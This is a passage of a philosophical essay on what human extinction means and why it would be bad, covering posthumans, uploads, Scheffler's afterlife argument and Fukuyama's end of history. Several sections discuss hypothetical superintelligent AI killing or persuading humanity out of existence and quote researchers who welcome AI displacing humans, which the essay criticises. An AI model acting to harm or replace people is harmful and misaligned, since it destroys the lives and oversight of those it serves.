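Bostrom's definition rests on a serious argument. If you discovered that a neighbour you had known for years belonged to a different species that looks like ours, you would be astonished, but you would have no reason to value her life or her company any less. This suggests that her species was never what mattered about her. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, where he says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish and not for being *Homo sapiens*. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay in The American Scholar, compares people like Ord with writers who think the Earth would be no worse off without us. It observes that both groups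 expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but Ord's side expects it to happen "by climbing instead of falling".

Torres objects that people who hold this view should not say they are trying to prevent human extinction, at least not without explaining what they mean. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Torres argues that most readers took "extinction" to mean the disappearance of our species. Yet many of the ideas behind the statement come from transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond the human condition, and from longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. According to Torres, both groups want to avoid final and normative extinction but are largely indifferent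 to whether *Homo sapiens* survives. Some would count its disappearance as progress if the right successors took over.

Torres is right that the word hides a disagreement, and it could have practical consequences. Two people who had signed the same statement against extinction could disagree about whether a government should fund a gene-editing programme that would probably produce a new species within three centuries. Someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* would oppose it as a slow extinction. Ord has written that keeping humanity for ever as it is now might "squander our legacy", so he could see a permanent ban as the greater danger.

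The objection is weaker as an account of the statement itself. The statement is about extinction from AI, and almost anyone would consider it a disaster if an AI killed everyone next year, whether or not they hope for posthumans. Torres also concedes that not all the signatories share the outlook. Thinking that the species could end without catastrophe is also different from wanting it to end. Bostrom and Ord could welcome posthumans who live beside ordinary humans, as in the third row of the table, although Torres doubts that this arrangement would last.

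In the Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres calls for opposition to any posthuman being that would replace or marginalise our species in the next few centuries or millennia. But in the 2025 paper, Torres leans towards the view that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On that view alone, there would be little reason to object to a replacement that hurt nobody and shortened no lives. Torres admits to some sympathy with other views, including one called humanism, and the call to defend "Team Human" seems to need a view of that kind.

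Some computer scientists say openly that machines will replace us and that this is fine, so they don't need a broad definition of "humanity". Truthdig quotes several. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described himself in 1989 as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". He calls the machines the children of our minds. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, says that succession to AI is inevitable, that AI may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist the succession. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, calls digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution. When someone challenged him, he accused them of speciesism, meaning prejudice in favour of one's own species.

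Sutton's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Everyone's death is inevitable, but people still wear seat belts because it matters when and how they die. Even if machines were certain to replace humans eventually, it would matter greatly whether this happened in thirty years by force or in thirty thousand years with everyone's agreement. Page's appeal to evolution has a similar weakness, because natural selection has no plan and therefore no next step that anyone has a duty to take.

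Page's charge of speciesism is harder to dismiss. If a machine really were conscious and could suffer, ignoring its interests because it is made of silicon would be prejudice. But someone can accept this and still object to the replacement of humans, because respecting a machine's interests does not require giving up our place to it. Torres adds that most pessimists who want humanity to die out insist that it do so voluntarily, by having no more children, whereas the arguments of Moravec, Sutton and Page would apply just as well to a violent takeover.

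Some supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants superintelligent AI as soon as possible, deny that they want to replace anyone. The investor Garry Tan, for example, says that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. Truthdig contrasts this with an issue of the movement's newsletter, which says that its ideology "isn't human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness is good. Both statements may be sincere, since people in the same movement can disagree.

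One could also build artificial successors while regarding human extinction as a disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans should preserve their species if they can. But if a slow threat such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable viruses were about to wipe them out, they could prepare humanoid robots that learn human characteristics by imitation and so preserve at least part of what was valuable about humanity. This would not work against a sudden nuclear war unless people had built the robots in advance. These robots might be much the same as Moravec's machines, but Lavazza and Vilaça see them as successors to an extinct humanity, and hold that nobody should hasten human extinction to make way for them.

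Their standard for an heir is rather low. They require it to be at least sentient or rational, and they suggest that even robots without consciousness could pass on human knowledge to visiting extraterrestrials. Anyone who thinks that value requires experience would call a planet of such robots a case of normative extinction, even if they preserved human knowledge. They also propose that a superintelligent AI that had killed everyone would still be a kind of successor, since humans had made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who murdered Abel and went on to have descendants, some good and some bad. But Cain's descendants were human because Cain was, whereas it is disputed whether the AI belongs to humanity in that sense.

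According to an essay in The American Scholar, the bioethicist Leon Kass thinks that human nature consists partly in limits, and that people who overcame them would lose their dignity. He trusts the repugnance that many feel at cloning and genetic engineering. The essay objects that repugnance is a poor guide, since most people once felt it about racial mixing and homosexuality. It finds a better argument behind Kass's view, that a good life involves striving and would be worth less if technology handed it to us.

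That argument has little to do with species. It counts against contented *Homo sapiens* who never had to try at anything, but not against gene-edited people who set themselves difficult tasks. It also gives transhumanists some common ground with Kojève. They like to quote the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling humans that they alone could shape themselves as they pleased. A being that refuses to accept even its own nature as given sounds very much like Kojève's Man. By that standard, engineers who redesign the human body are as human as anyone, but their descendants might not be if the redesign turned out so well that nobody wanted to change anything again.

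### Can harmless steps add up to extinction?

Defenders of gradual transformation have an argument that seems to make all these definitions unnecessary. People alive today are human, and human parents have human children, since nobody gives birth to another species. So our descendants will be human however long the line continues and however much they change, and humanity can't go extinct by changing gradually.

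The argument implies that nobody alive today is human. Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same apes, which lived millions of years ago and were not human. If children always belong to the same species as their parents, then those apes' children weren't human either, nor were their grandchildren, and so on down to us. Since we are human, the rule must fail somewhere, even though no one can point to the generation where it fails.

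A series of small changes can amount to phyletic extinction even though no single change does. One of the usual tests for whether two groups belong to the same species is whether they can interbreed. Members of each generation could have children with members of the next, but small differences add up, and members of the first could not have had children with members of the ten-thousandth. Finneron-Burns makes a related point about numbers when she compares humanity to a heap of sand. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but a million grains are a heap and one grain is not.

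Something valuable can be lost just as gradually. Suppose that a people's language has 20,000 words and that each generation drops 100 of them. Parents and children always understand each other, and few people notice the loss. After 200 generations no words are left, and the descendants are in the condition that Kojève compared to the language of bees. That would be normative extinction, even though no disaster occurred. On the other hand, if every generation were a little healthier and kinder than the last, the result might be an excellent new species. So the fact that a change is gradual doesn't show whether its outcome is good. Gradual change has the advantage that nobody need die early, but each generation decides only about its own step, so nobody ever decides whether to make the whole change.

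The argument applies only where there are parents and children. Gene-edited people would have both, so biologists could describe their arrival as pseudoextinction, but nobody gives birth to an upload. Imagining a surgeon who replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with electronic parts doesn't restore the continuity, even if no single replacement seems to kill her. A chain of small steps can't show that the patient is still there at the end, or that anyone is, just as it can't show that we are still the apes we came from.

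An AI that engineers build from nothing has no such chain behind it, and Moravec is using a metaphor when he calls it our child. If humans dwindled while such machines flourished, humans would have died out as the dodo did, rather than turned into something else. There would be a last human, even if the decline took a thousand years.

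## Which reasons for fearing extinction does transformed survival answer?

People have several reasons for thinking extinction bad, and transformed survival answers some of them much better than others. Suppose Marta's friend fears extinction because he doesn't want his two young daughters to die in a pandemic. Her forecast gives him no comfort, since uploads could flourish even if the pandemic killed both girls. If he instead fears extinction because he hopes somebody will still be listening to Bach in a thousand years, her forecast might be all he needs.

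### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of dying out, "Going Extinct", from the condition that follows it, "Being Extinct". Similarly, a person may dread a painful death but not the thought of no longer existing, or may dread both. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad, at least to the extent that people suffered or died early against their will. Those whom Torres calls equivalence theorists think extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Further-loss theorists think that being extinct is also bad. Pro-extinctionists, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

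The 2025 paper applies these positions to a superintelligent AI that causes our extinction. The AI might attack with drones and engineered pathogens, kill everyone instantly without pain or warning, or persuade everybody, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, so that the species dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would call the attack the worst possible catastrophe but would not object to the persuasion. Their verdict on the instant killing depends on whether death can harm someone who never notices it. A further-loss theorist would object to all three. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

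Successors can make up for some of what would be missing without humans, but they can't undo anyone's death. Torres focuses on an AI that has no moral value of its own, which leaves open what each theorist should think if an AI that killed humanity, or something it built, were an excellent successor.

### The people alive now

One reason to fear extinction is that a catastrophe that caused it would kill more than eight billion people, many of them slowly and in terror, and nothing that came afterwards would make up for this. If someone murders a woman and gives her house to a deserving family, the family's happiness does nothing for her. Transformed survival answers this reason only if it happens instead of the killing.

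But early death can't fully explain why extinction seems so bad. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. In that case other people will survive them, but it is not obvious why that matters so much.

In 2017 Finneron-Burns argued that causing extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who already exist. She relied on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considered four complaints against extinction: that millions of people would never be born, that rational life and civilisation would disappear, that existing people would suffer pain or early death, and that they would suffer psychologically. Only the last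 two count, because only people who exist can object on their own behalf. If every couple on Earth freely decided against having children, nobody would be wronged, even if the Earth were left empty. On this argument, who comes after us has no bearing on whether causing extinction is wrong, so killing everyone would be wrong even if wonderful beings inherited the Earth.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that she assumes merely possible people can have no claim to be brought into existence, though nothing in contractualism rules such claims out. But if possible people do have them, there are far too many to satisfy. Every child conceived takes the place of countless others who might have been, and an upload that came to exist in the year 3000 would not satisfy the claim of the farmer's daughter who might have lived then instead.

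Another reply is that extinction would wrong people in the past. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that our forebears gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and that extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. One advantage of this reply is that the people wronged actually existed. It also matters, on this view, what our successors are like. A suffragette who went to prison so that women could vote would probably recognise uploads who hold elections as the posterity she had in mind. She would be less likely to recognise Kojève's contented animals, who belong to her species but have no political questions left to decide.

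Finneron-Burns's complaint about distress also covers despair at the end of humanity itself. In an ordinary disaster, people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Torres notes that this would be false in an extinction, and that people who knew it might suffer a kind of despair that other catastrophes don't cause. The narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, who outlives everyone else in a plague, feels this despair. Successors could relieve some of it, at least for a dying generation that had raised them and grown fond of them.

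### The people who might have lived

In 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population of eight billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add only another 80 million. Yet Parfit thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent, because it includes everything of value the future would have held. The astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated that 500 trillion more people might live if the population stayed at its size at the time for another ten million years and people lived to 100.

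Parfit's comparison assumes that if *Homo sapiens* dies out, nobody else lives the lives future humans would have lived. If uploads or gene-edited people live them, someone who cares about the total amount of happiness has lost little or nothing, and may have gained. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who concluded that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. The concern for future happiness that makes Parfit's total war so terrible can therefore become an argument for replacing humanity.

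Many people think this reasoning has gone wrong. One objection is that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract reproduced by Queen's University, adds that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia simply by being larger. A trillion people drugged into mild contentment may well have more happiness in total than a billion who live as well as anyone ever has, but few people would be much upset to learn that extinction had prevented the trillion from existing. So even if Kojève's contented animals multiplied until their happiness exceeded all the happiness in history so far, it wouldn't follow that nothing important had been lost.

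Parfit also described people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about what Sidgwick called the ideal goods, meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They think extinction would be very bad because the highest achievements are probably still to come. Uploads who did physics and wrote operas would answer their worry, but contented animals would not. Finneron-Burns thinks people with this view should regard everyone losing the ability to reason as no better than extinction.

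If Kojève's universal and homogeneous state already existed, humanity would have achieved the political ideal good of a just world community, and extinction could no longer interrupt the work of building it. Anyone who feared extinction only because that work was unfinished would have less to fear after history than before. Extinction would still destroy the community itself.

### What gives present lives their point

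The losses discussed so far fall on the dead and the unborn. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the absence of future people would also damage the lives of people who are not going to die early. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. In his doomsday case, you will live out your natural life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In his infertility case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone alive can expect a normal lifespan, but no more children will ever be born. This second case removes the distraction of friends and relatives dying in the impact.

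Some projects would obviously lose their point. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer has little reason to continue if she doesn't expect to find one before the last patients die. Scheffler thinks people would lose interest in much more than these projects. In James's novel they lose interest even in food, sex and nature, and Scheffler expects something like the "apathy, anomie, and despair" that the review *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes. The review also points out that his prediction is surprising, since many people have given up hope of personal immortality and still care about their work and their families. If Scheffler is right, they can cope better with their own future non-existence than with the non-existence of people they will never meet.

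According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, part of his explanation is that to value something is to want it to last. Traditions let people preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime and see themselves as its custodians. For example, a woman who teaches her niece a folk song is looking after something she received and hopes others will keep.

The infertility case may not prove as much as Scheffler wants. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that it combines two losses, the death of the present generation and the lack of a future generation to replace it, so it can't show which loss people mind more. He recommends that philosophers consult social scientists, because how people value future generations is an empirical question. The argument also doesn't seem to apply to some activities. For example, a nurse who eases a patient's pain tonight has done something worthwhile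 whatever happens in a hundred years.

Whether transformed survival would help depends on the project. If uploads were going to replace every human being, a composer could go on writing for them, and a historian could hope that they would correct her mistakes. A winemaker would have more reason to worry, unless the uploads could taste. A cancer researcher's work might become pointless, because uploads don't get tumours, but she would have little to regret if the disease had disappeared. A transformation that kills nobody can still end projects that depend on people staying roughly as they were. The snobs in Kojève's note on Japan would keep the tea ceremony going, which counts in favour of their kind of survival.

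Scheffler's reason also depends on what people expect to happen. The apathy sets in while everyone is still alive, because they believe nobody will follow them. If the people in James's novel had gene-edited infants to look after, much of their malaise would presumably lift. A promise that a laboratory would one day build conscious machines might relieve it less, even if the machines were going to live just as well.

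### Humanity for its own sake

Frick's reason is that humanity has value for its own sake, which does not depend on anyone's projects. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) calls this "final value" and contrasts it with the view that we should sustain humanity in order to maximise the number of happy lives. If only the number mattered, it would be no worse for trillions of people to exist all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over millions of years. Someone who loves the Welsh language would reject a similar bargain, in which the number of speakers doubled for a century and the language then died, because she wants it to last.

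According to Finneron-Burns, Frick finds this value in a "sense of history" and in the capacities for reason and culture that her own definition of humanity includes. He wants humanity to flourish, not merely to survive. Contented animals wouldn't meet this standard, but uploads might, and so might an AI with these capacities.

But they pass only if the capacities are all that matters. Mogensen places Frick among those who emphasise *conserving* valuable things that already exist, and people who conserve something do not usually accept a substitute merely because it is as good. A museum director would not let a Vermeer burn in exchange for a newly painted picture of equal merit. If humanity is like the Vermeer, a civilisation of machines could match all its achievements without preserving it. Gene-edited descendants are a harder case, because they continue something instead of starting afresh.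 Restorers have repainted parts of many old pictures, and people still consider them the originals, although enough repainting would destroy them.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against counting any value of this kind alongside the welfare of future lives, because the two will sometimes conflict and he sees no plausible way to resolve this. Suppose a government must choose between a future in which *Homo sapiens* survives with its culture intact and one in which less cultured but much happier beings take over. Someone who accepts both values has to say how much happiness the culture is worth. Fanciullo concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction come from the welfare of future lives alone. That avoids the conflict but leaves the problem of Clifton's huge dystopia. A person can also reasonably care about two things without having an exchange rate between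 them, as most parents of two children do.

### Someone to remember us

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, holds that humanity will end at some point and that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when. From their own point of view, though, people want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children. Lenman thinks this wish can be a central part of a good life, but that someone who has children regardless of how badly those children will suffer has taken it too far.

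Torres quotes a bleaker form of the same thought from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who warned that extinction would bring a "second death" to everyone who had already died. The dead have not wholly disappeared as long as someone remembers them or could find out about them, but once nobody can do either, it would be "as if they had never been".

To satisfy this wish, successors must have memory and curiosity, but it is hard to see why they would need our bodies. Posthumans who read Jane Austen would satisfy it, but a machine that stored every diary ever written and never consulted one would not, nor would contented animals who couldn't read. This demand differs from Scheffler's. If an AI completes a mathematician's half-finished proof without ever having heard of her, her project has a successor, but nobody is thinking about her.

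### A massacre and a handover

Two imagined futures show how differently these reasons can apply. In the massacre, an AI kills everyone on Earth within a week. Conscious machines then build a civilisation kinder, wiser and more inventive than ours, and they study human history with sorrow. In the handover, everyone lives a normal lifespan, and the last generation of *Homo sapiens* freely chooses to have only posthuman children, whose genes differ so much from their parents' that biologists classify them as a new species. The parents raise them, grow old and die. To keep the comparison fair, the successors are equally numerous, happy and gifted in both futures, and each civilisation lasts a billion years.

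| Reason for thinking extinction bad | Does it count against the massacre? | Does it count against the handover? |
|---|---|---|
| Death and suffering of people now alive | Yes, as strongly as possible | No |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualist complaint | Yes | No, if the choice is really free |
| Loss of future happiness | Hardly at all | No |
| Loss of science, art and justice | No, once the machines recover them | No |
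| Loss of point in present projects | Little if the attack is a surprise, a great deal if people see it coming | Only for projects that need unchanged humans |
| Final value of humanity | Yes, if humanity itself must continue; perhaps not, if its capacities are enough | Only if humanity must remain *Homo sapiens* |
| Wish for successors who remember us | Not on the face of it, though few would want these heirs | No |

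The massacre's entry for future happiness is perhaps surprising, but it reflects how little the killing reduces the total. If each of the eight billion victims loses forty years of life, 320 billion years are lost. Ten billion machines living for a billion years would have ten billion billion years, about thirty million times as many. Someone who cared only about the sum would therefore see the massacre as slightly worse than the handover. Nearly everyone else would see it as a monstrous crime, so they must care about something besides the sum. A utilitarian can fairly reply that nobody should ever act on the comparison, because killers are unlikely to found a kind civilisation. But that doesn't explain what is wrong with the massacre if the civilisation does turn out well.

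The wish for successors also gives a strange result, because the machines remember their victims, which is what Lenman says people want. Yet a novelist would probably not be consoled to learn that her murderer will keep her books in print. The wish seems to include some hope that one's successors will be people one could have been glad of. Parents in the handover can be glad of their children in a way that victims of the massacre could never be glad of the machines.

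Whether the handover wrongs anyone depends heavily on whether people choose it freely. Suppose a couple want an ordinary daughter but expect that no school or employer will take her, because nearly everyone else's children are posthuman. They edit her genes and regret it. Nobody has forced them, but they might reasonably reject the arrangements that left them with that choice. The last ordinary people might also be lonely, even among kind posthumans, and their distress matters under Finneron-Burns's 2017 argument.

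If a human body has to belong to *Homo sapiens*, the definition in her later paper implies that humanity ends after the handover, when the last of the parents dies. She also says there that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her earlier argument implies that the parents have wronged nobody. These conclusions are consistent, because people can lose something valuable without anyone having done wrong.

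### Agreeing about the future and disagreeing about the loss

Marta and her friend could agree on every detail of how the handover will go and still disagree about whether anything had been lost. Marta finds no one who is worse off, and no happiness or achievement that is missing. Her friend thinks that a particular thing he valued, the human species with its own peculiar way of living, has ceased to exist. He doesn't think better successors make up for this, any more than a new friend makes up for an old one who has died. Telling him more about how well the posthumans live won't change his mind, because he already accepts that they live well.

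Mantella, in *La dictadura del futuro*, suspects that few people in the West would side with the friend. He thinks most would gladly stop being *Homo sapiens* if they could still feel, think, speak and judge, especially if they got longer or better lives in return. He may be right, though he offers no survey. Some might answer differently if asked about their grandchildren instead of themselves.

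People who agree that the handover involves no loss may still disagree about other cases. An equivalence theorist approves of the handover because nobody suffers or dies early. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible approves because the posthuman children will be happy. If the last generation has no children at all, the equivalence theorist still has no objection, but the utilitarian thinks, with Sidgwick, that they have committed a terrible crime. If the children behave exactly like happy people but have no conscious experiences, the utilitarian will again be horrified, while the equivalence theorist will object only if the parents find out and grieve.

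The friend's sense of loss need not be a moral complaint either. Mantella notes that writers on extinction often leave it unclear whether they are describing a duty, a wish or something closer to an aesthetic preference. Torres would find it a pity if humanity disappeared before completing its scientific picture of the world, but treats this as a preference outside morality. Similarly, an old man may mourn the dialect that will die with him because all the children in his village have grown up speaking a more useful language. He can do this without thinking the children did anything wrong or wishing they had chosen otherwise.

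## Does expecting history to end make extinction less likely?

If history must reach a goal, humanity must survive at least until then. Marta's friend could not consistently believe that history is guaranteed to end with uploads and still fear that an engineered virus will kill everyone next year. Several famous philosophers have thought that history has a goal, but they gave much better reasons for thinking that history would stop once it reached the goal than for thinking that it would reach it.

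### Histories with a goal

In the oldest version of this expectation, God guarantees that history will reach its proper end. Fukuyama told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, that Christianity was one precedent for the idea of progressive history, because Christian history begins in the Garden of Eden and ends with a final revelation, when God calls humanity back. A Christian may dread the Last Judgement, but if God has fixed how history ends, she needn't worry that a virus will end it sooner.

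Immanuel Kant relied on nature instead in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*. He assumed that every natural capacity has a purpose and will sooner or later develop fully. No one lives long enough to develop reason fully, so the human species has to do it over many generations. Kant thought conflict drives this development. People want company but also want to outdo their neighbours, which he called unsocial sociability, and their rivalry makes them work, invent and eventually submit to laws. He expected exhausting wars to push states into a federation in much the same way. If everyone died first, human reason would never have developed fully, and Kant's assumption would be false.

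The assumption is hard to defend. An oak drops thousands of acorns, and nearly all of them rot or are eaten. A gifted child who dies at six never develops her reason, and it isn't clear why a whole species could not also die out before developing its own.

Kant was also less confident than this summary suggests. He offered his universal history as an idea that might make sense of the historical record, and in the same essay he asked whether human discord might end in barbaric devastation that wiped out civilisation and all its progress. He hoped history would lead to lasting peace, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he warned that a war of extermination would bring it about only in the vast graveyard of the human race.

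Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, explains why Hegel and Marx expected history to end. Both thought that human societies would stop evolving once people had a form of society that satisfied their deepest longings, which for Hegel was the liberal state and for Marx was communism. By then, all the really big questions would have been answered. This gives people a reason to keep such a society once they have it, but it doesn't show that they will reach it before going extinct.

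Marx and Engels write at the start of the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that earlier class struggles ended either in the revolutionary remaking of society or in the common ruin of the contending classes. Later they call the victory of the proletariat inevitable, but they don't explain why common ruin is no longer possible. They were writing a century before nuclear weapons made it possible for a conflict to ruin everyone, including people outside the contending classes.

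### Why extinction was once hard to imagine

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that Europeans had no clear idea of human extinction until the Enlightenment, although they had told stories about the end of the world for thousands of years. An apocalypse gives earlier events their final meaning, for example by rewarding the good and punishing the wicked, whereas extinction would remove everyone for whom events could have meaning. A medieval sermon on the Last Judgement is therefore not an early warning about extinction, even if it describes mass death.

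Moynihan describes several beliefs that kept people from seeing that humanity could go extinct. One was belief in providence, which held that a just God had arranged the world so that nothing of real value could disappear from it for good. Another was what the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude. It held that whatever can exist does exist at some time, so a species that vanished would sooner or later return. The French philosopher Denis Diderot granted that people might die out, but supposed that nature would eventually produce the same two-legged animal again. Many educated people also thought other planets were inhabited, so the loss of humanity would matter to the universe about as much as the loss of one village matters to a country.

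These beliefs weakened as evidence came in. Around 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier persuaded his colleagues that mammoths and other fossil animals were extinct, and later astronomers looked for life elsewhere without finding any. People could then see that humanity might die out and never be replaced.

Belief that history has a goal, like belief in providence, can keep people from considering extinction. Someone who is sure that humanity will reach the goal can accept the evidence about viruses without asking what would follow from it. But if Marta has thought about viruses and still expects uploads, the fact that similar beliefs once kept other people from seeing the danger does not show that hers is false.

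### The missing step

If humanity reaches the end of history, it will have survived until then, but it doesn't follow that humanity will get there. Everyone who finishes a marathon is alive, but a runner with a weak heart can't use that fact to estimate his own chances. People are tempted to make this mistake because they tend to describe a future by how it ends. When Marta imagines uploads talking to each other in a virtual garden, she is imagining a future in which humanity has already avoided extinction.

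The chance of reaching a post-historical future is a product of two numbers:

chance of reaching it = chance of surviving long enough × chance that history ends, given survival

Arguments about recognition, ideology or markets mainly affect the second number. Even if Marta persuaded her friend that it is 100 per cent, he could still think the first is 70 per cent, which would leave a 30 per cent chance of extinction.

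Marta could fairly reply that she didn't infer survival from her forecast. She may be 99 per cent confident, all things considered, that history will end with people alive, in which case she can't consistently put the chance of extinction before then above 1 per cent. But she could only have reached 99 per cent by first considering wars, viruses and everything else that might kill everyone. Her forecast already includes her estimate of the danger, so she can't use it as evidence that the danger is small.

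She might add that *Homo sapiens* has survived for some 300,000 years. That is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people all along, but weak evidence about dangers that have existed for less than a century. Anyone who looks back over history will also find that humanity survived, because extinction would have left no one to look back.

Fukuyama doesn't commit the fallacy in its crude form. In an afterword to a later edition of his book, he denied that his theory was a rigid determinism like Marxism (Fukuyama, 2006). He wrote that underlying forces should lead to more democracy at the end of the process than at the beginning. He told Mounk that the question is where the arrow of history is pointing, which doesn't guarantee that history will get there.

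### Could a catastrophe undo modern science?

In his 1989 essay in The National Interest, Fukuyama treats nuclear war as a danger of the century then closing. He describes liberalism's struggles with a series of rivals, the last of which, a revised form of Marxism, had threatened to lead to "the ultimate apocalypse of nuclear war". Because this account traces the danger to an ideology, the danger seems to go away when the ideology loses, even though thousands of warheads remained in their silos.

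According to RealClearHistory's *Is Humanity Just Beginning?*, many people at the time felt that the threat of apocalypse was receding. Fukuyama divided the world into historical and post-historical societies, and expected large wars to end as more countries became post-historical. But the essay also lists ways humanity might end itself, including climate change, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI, none of which requires a clash of ideologies.

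Fukuyama discusses catastrophe at greater length in his 1992 book. He thinks two forces drive history, modern natural science and the struggle for recognition, an idea he took from Hegel and Kojève. He chose science because almost everyone agrees that it accumulates, and he thinks it pushes every country in the same direction. A state that ignores new weapons risks defeat by one that doesn't. Technology also lets people satisfy more and more desires, and he argues that capitalist economies use it best. He includes the struggle for recognition because he doesn't think science alone leads to democracy, since some technologically advanced countries have been authoritarian.

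On this view, history could reverse only if people lost science. Fukuyama doubts that a rich society would give it up voluntarily. An investment banker can leave his job and live by a lake, but a nation that did the same would lose modern medicine and become poor while it watched its neighbours stay rich. Freezing technology at its present level works for the Amish, but it would be harder in a large, unequal country, where people tolerate inequality partly because the economy is growing.

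Fukuyama then imagines a world war, fought with nuclear weapons or a new biological agent, that destroys the factories, libraries and universities of every advanced country. Some survivors turn against technology and perhaps found religions that forbid it. Even so, he argues, they would remember that the scientific method exists and what it can do. Ambitious states would use it to rearm. Peaceful states would have to do the same, a lesson he credits to Machiavelli, and science would gradually return.

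This is a reasonable argument about recovery, but it assumes survival. Fukuyama stipulates that the war does not cause a nuclear winter or anything else that makes the Earth completely uninhabitable. At the end of the chapter he states the exception, doubting that people could ever forget science except through "the physical annihilation of the human race". On the next page he leaves it out, writing that nothing foreseeable is likely to reverse the dominance of science, "even under the most extreme circumstances". The omission does little to weaken his argument, because he only wanted to show that history won't run backwards, and extinction would not reverse it. But a reader who took comfort from the second statement would be relying on his initial assumption that people survive.

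In Fukuyama's argument, science returns after the war because states want weapons, so humanity's recovery will eventually allow the survivors' descendants to fight the same war again. In Bostrom's pattern of recurrent collapse, even a small chance of extinction in each cycle adds up to a large one over many cycles.

### Trouble after the end

Fukuyama doesn't think reaching the end of history would remove the danger. In a 1995 essay quoted in First Things' *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama*, he wrote that people's fear of becoming last men might restart history. He expected the new history to be "much more terrible" than the old one, because nobody can uninvent modern weapons.

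He traces this fear to *thymos*, a Greek word he uses for the part of the soul that demands recognition. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, he sides with Hegel, who expected wars to continue at the end of history, against Kojève, who did not. Fukuyama says that nothing makes people feel as fully human as risking a violent death in a struggle, and that people whose lives are too peaceful will create dangers for themselves. His post-historical citizens might start a war because they were bored with the "complete security" that Kojève promised his post-historical animals.

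His evidence for this is thin. He mentions students who camped on American campuses in support of the Palestinians, and suggests that they wanted to be seen struggling for justice. But they may have cared about the Palestinians, and their willingness to sleep in a tent doesn't show that they would risk their lives. Even if the desire for danger is rare, though, it could matter a great deal in a world where small groups can build weapons that once required a government.

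In 2026 Fukuyama told Prospect that the end of history might turn out to be "a sort of cyclical thing". People who have lived under a dictatorship value liberal democracy, but a generation that has known nothing else begins to want an alternative. It tries one, learns how bad it is and returns to liberal democracy. This cycle can continue after a dictatorship that lasts thirty years, but not after one that starts a war in which everybody dies.

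### Why science may keep history open

By 1999 Fukuyama had decided that his thesis was wrong because history "cannot come to an end as long as modern natural science has no end". The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* reports that his essay "Second Thoughts" dismissed objections based on Russia's stalled reforms and the Asian economic crisis. He still thought liberal democracy and markets were the only viable options for a modern society. But he believed that within a few generations genetic engineering would create a new type of human being, which the radical ideologies had tried and failed to do. Human history would then end, and a posthuman history would begin.

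One of Fukuyama's examples might make extinction less likely. He thought it could become possible to breed less violent people, who would presumably start fewer wars. However, he told Walker that he worries about this kind of improvement. Governments have always wanted people to be more compliant, and labour camps and propaganda failed in the end because human nature resisted them. Engineering might succeed, and he thinks a population without risk-takers would lose its freedom and stop innovating. Such a population might also obey a reckless government that ordered it to build something dangerous.

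The biologist E. O. Wilson expected moral argument to keep *Homo sapiens* from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancement. Robin Fox, a social theorist, objected that Fukuyama's history covers only a few thousand of the millions of years in which human beings developed. Fox's objection is especially damaging to long forecasts, because we can learn only so much about whether a political order will last for 10,000 years from a pattern that is hardly older than that.

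In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama developed these second thoughts into a theory of human dignity. He argued that human rights rest on human nature, and in particular on what he called Factor X, a complex combination of traits that gives human beings their special moral status. No single trait is enough. He told Walker that his dog has emotions and probably some form of consciousness, and ought not to suffer, but that nobody would want her to vote.

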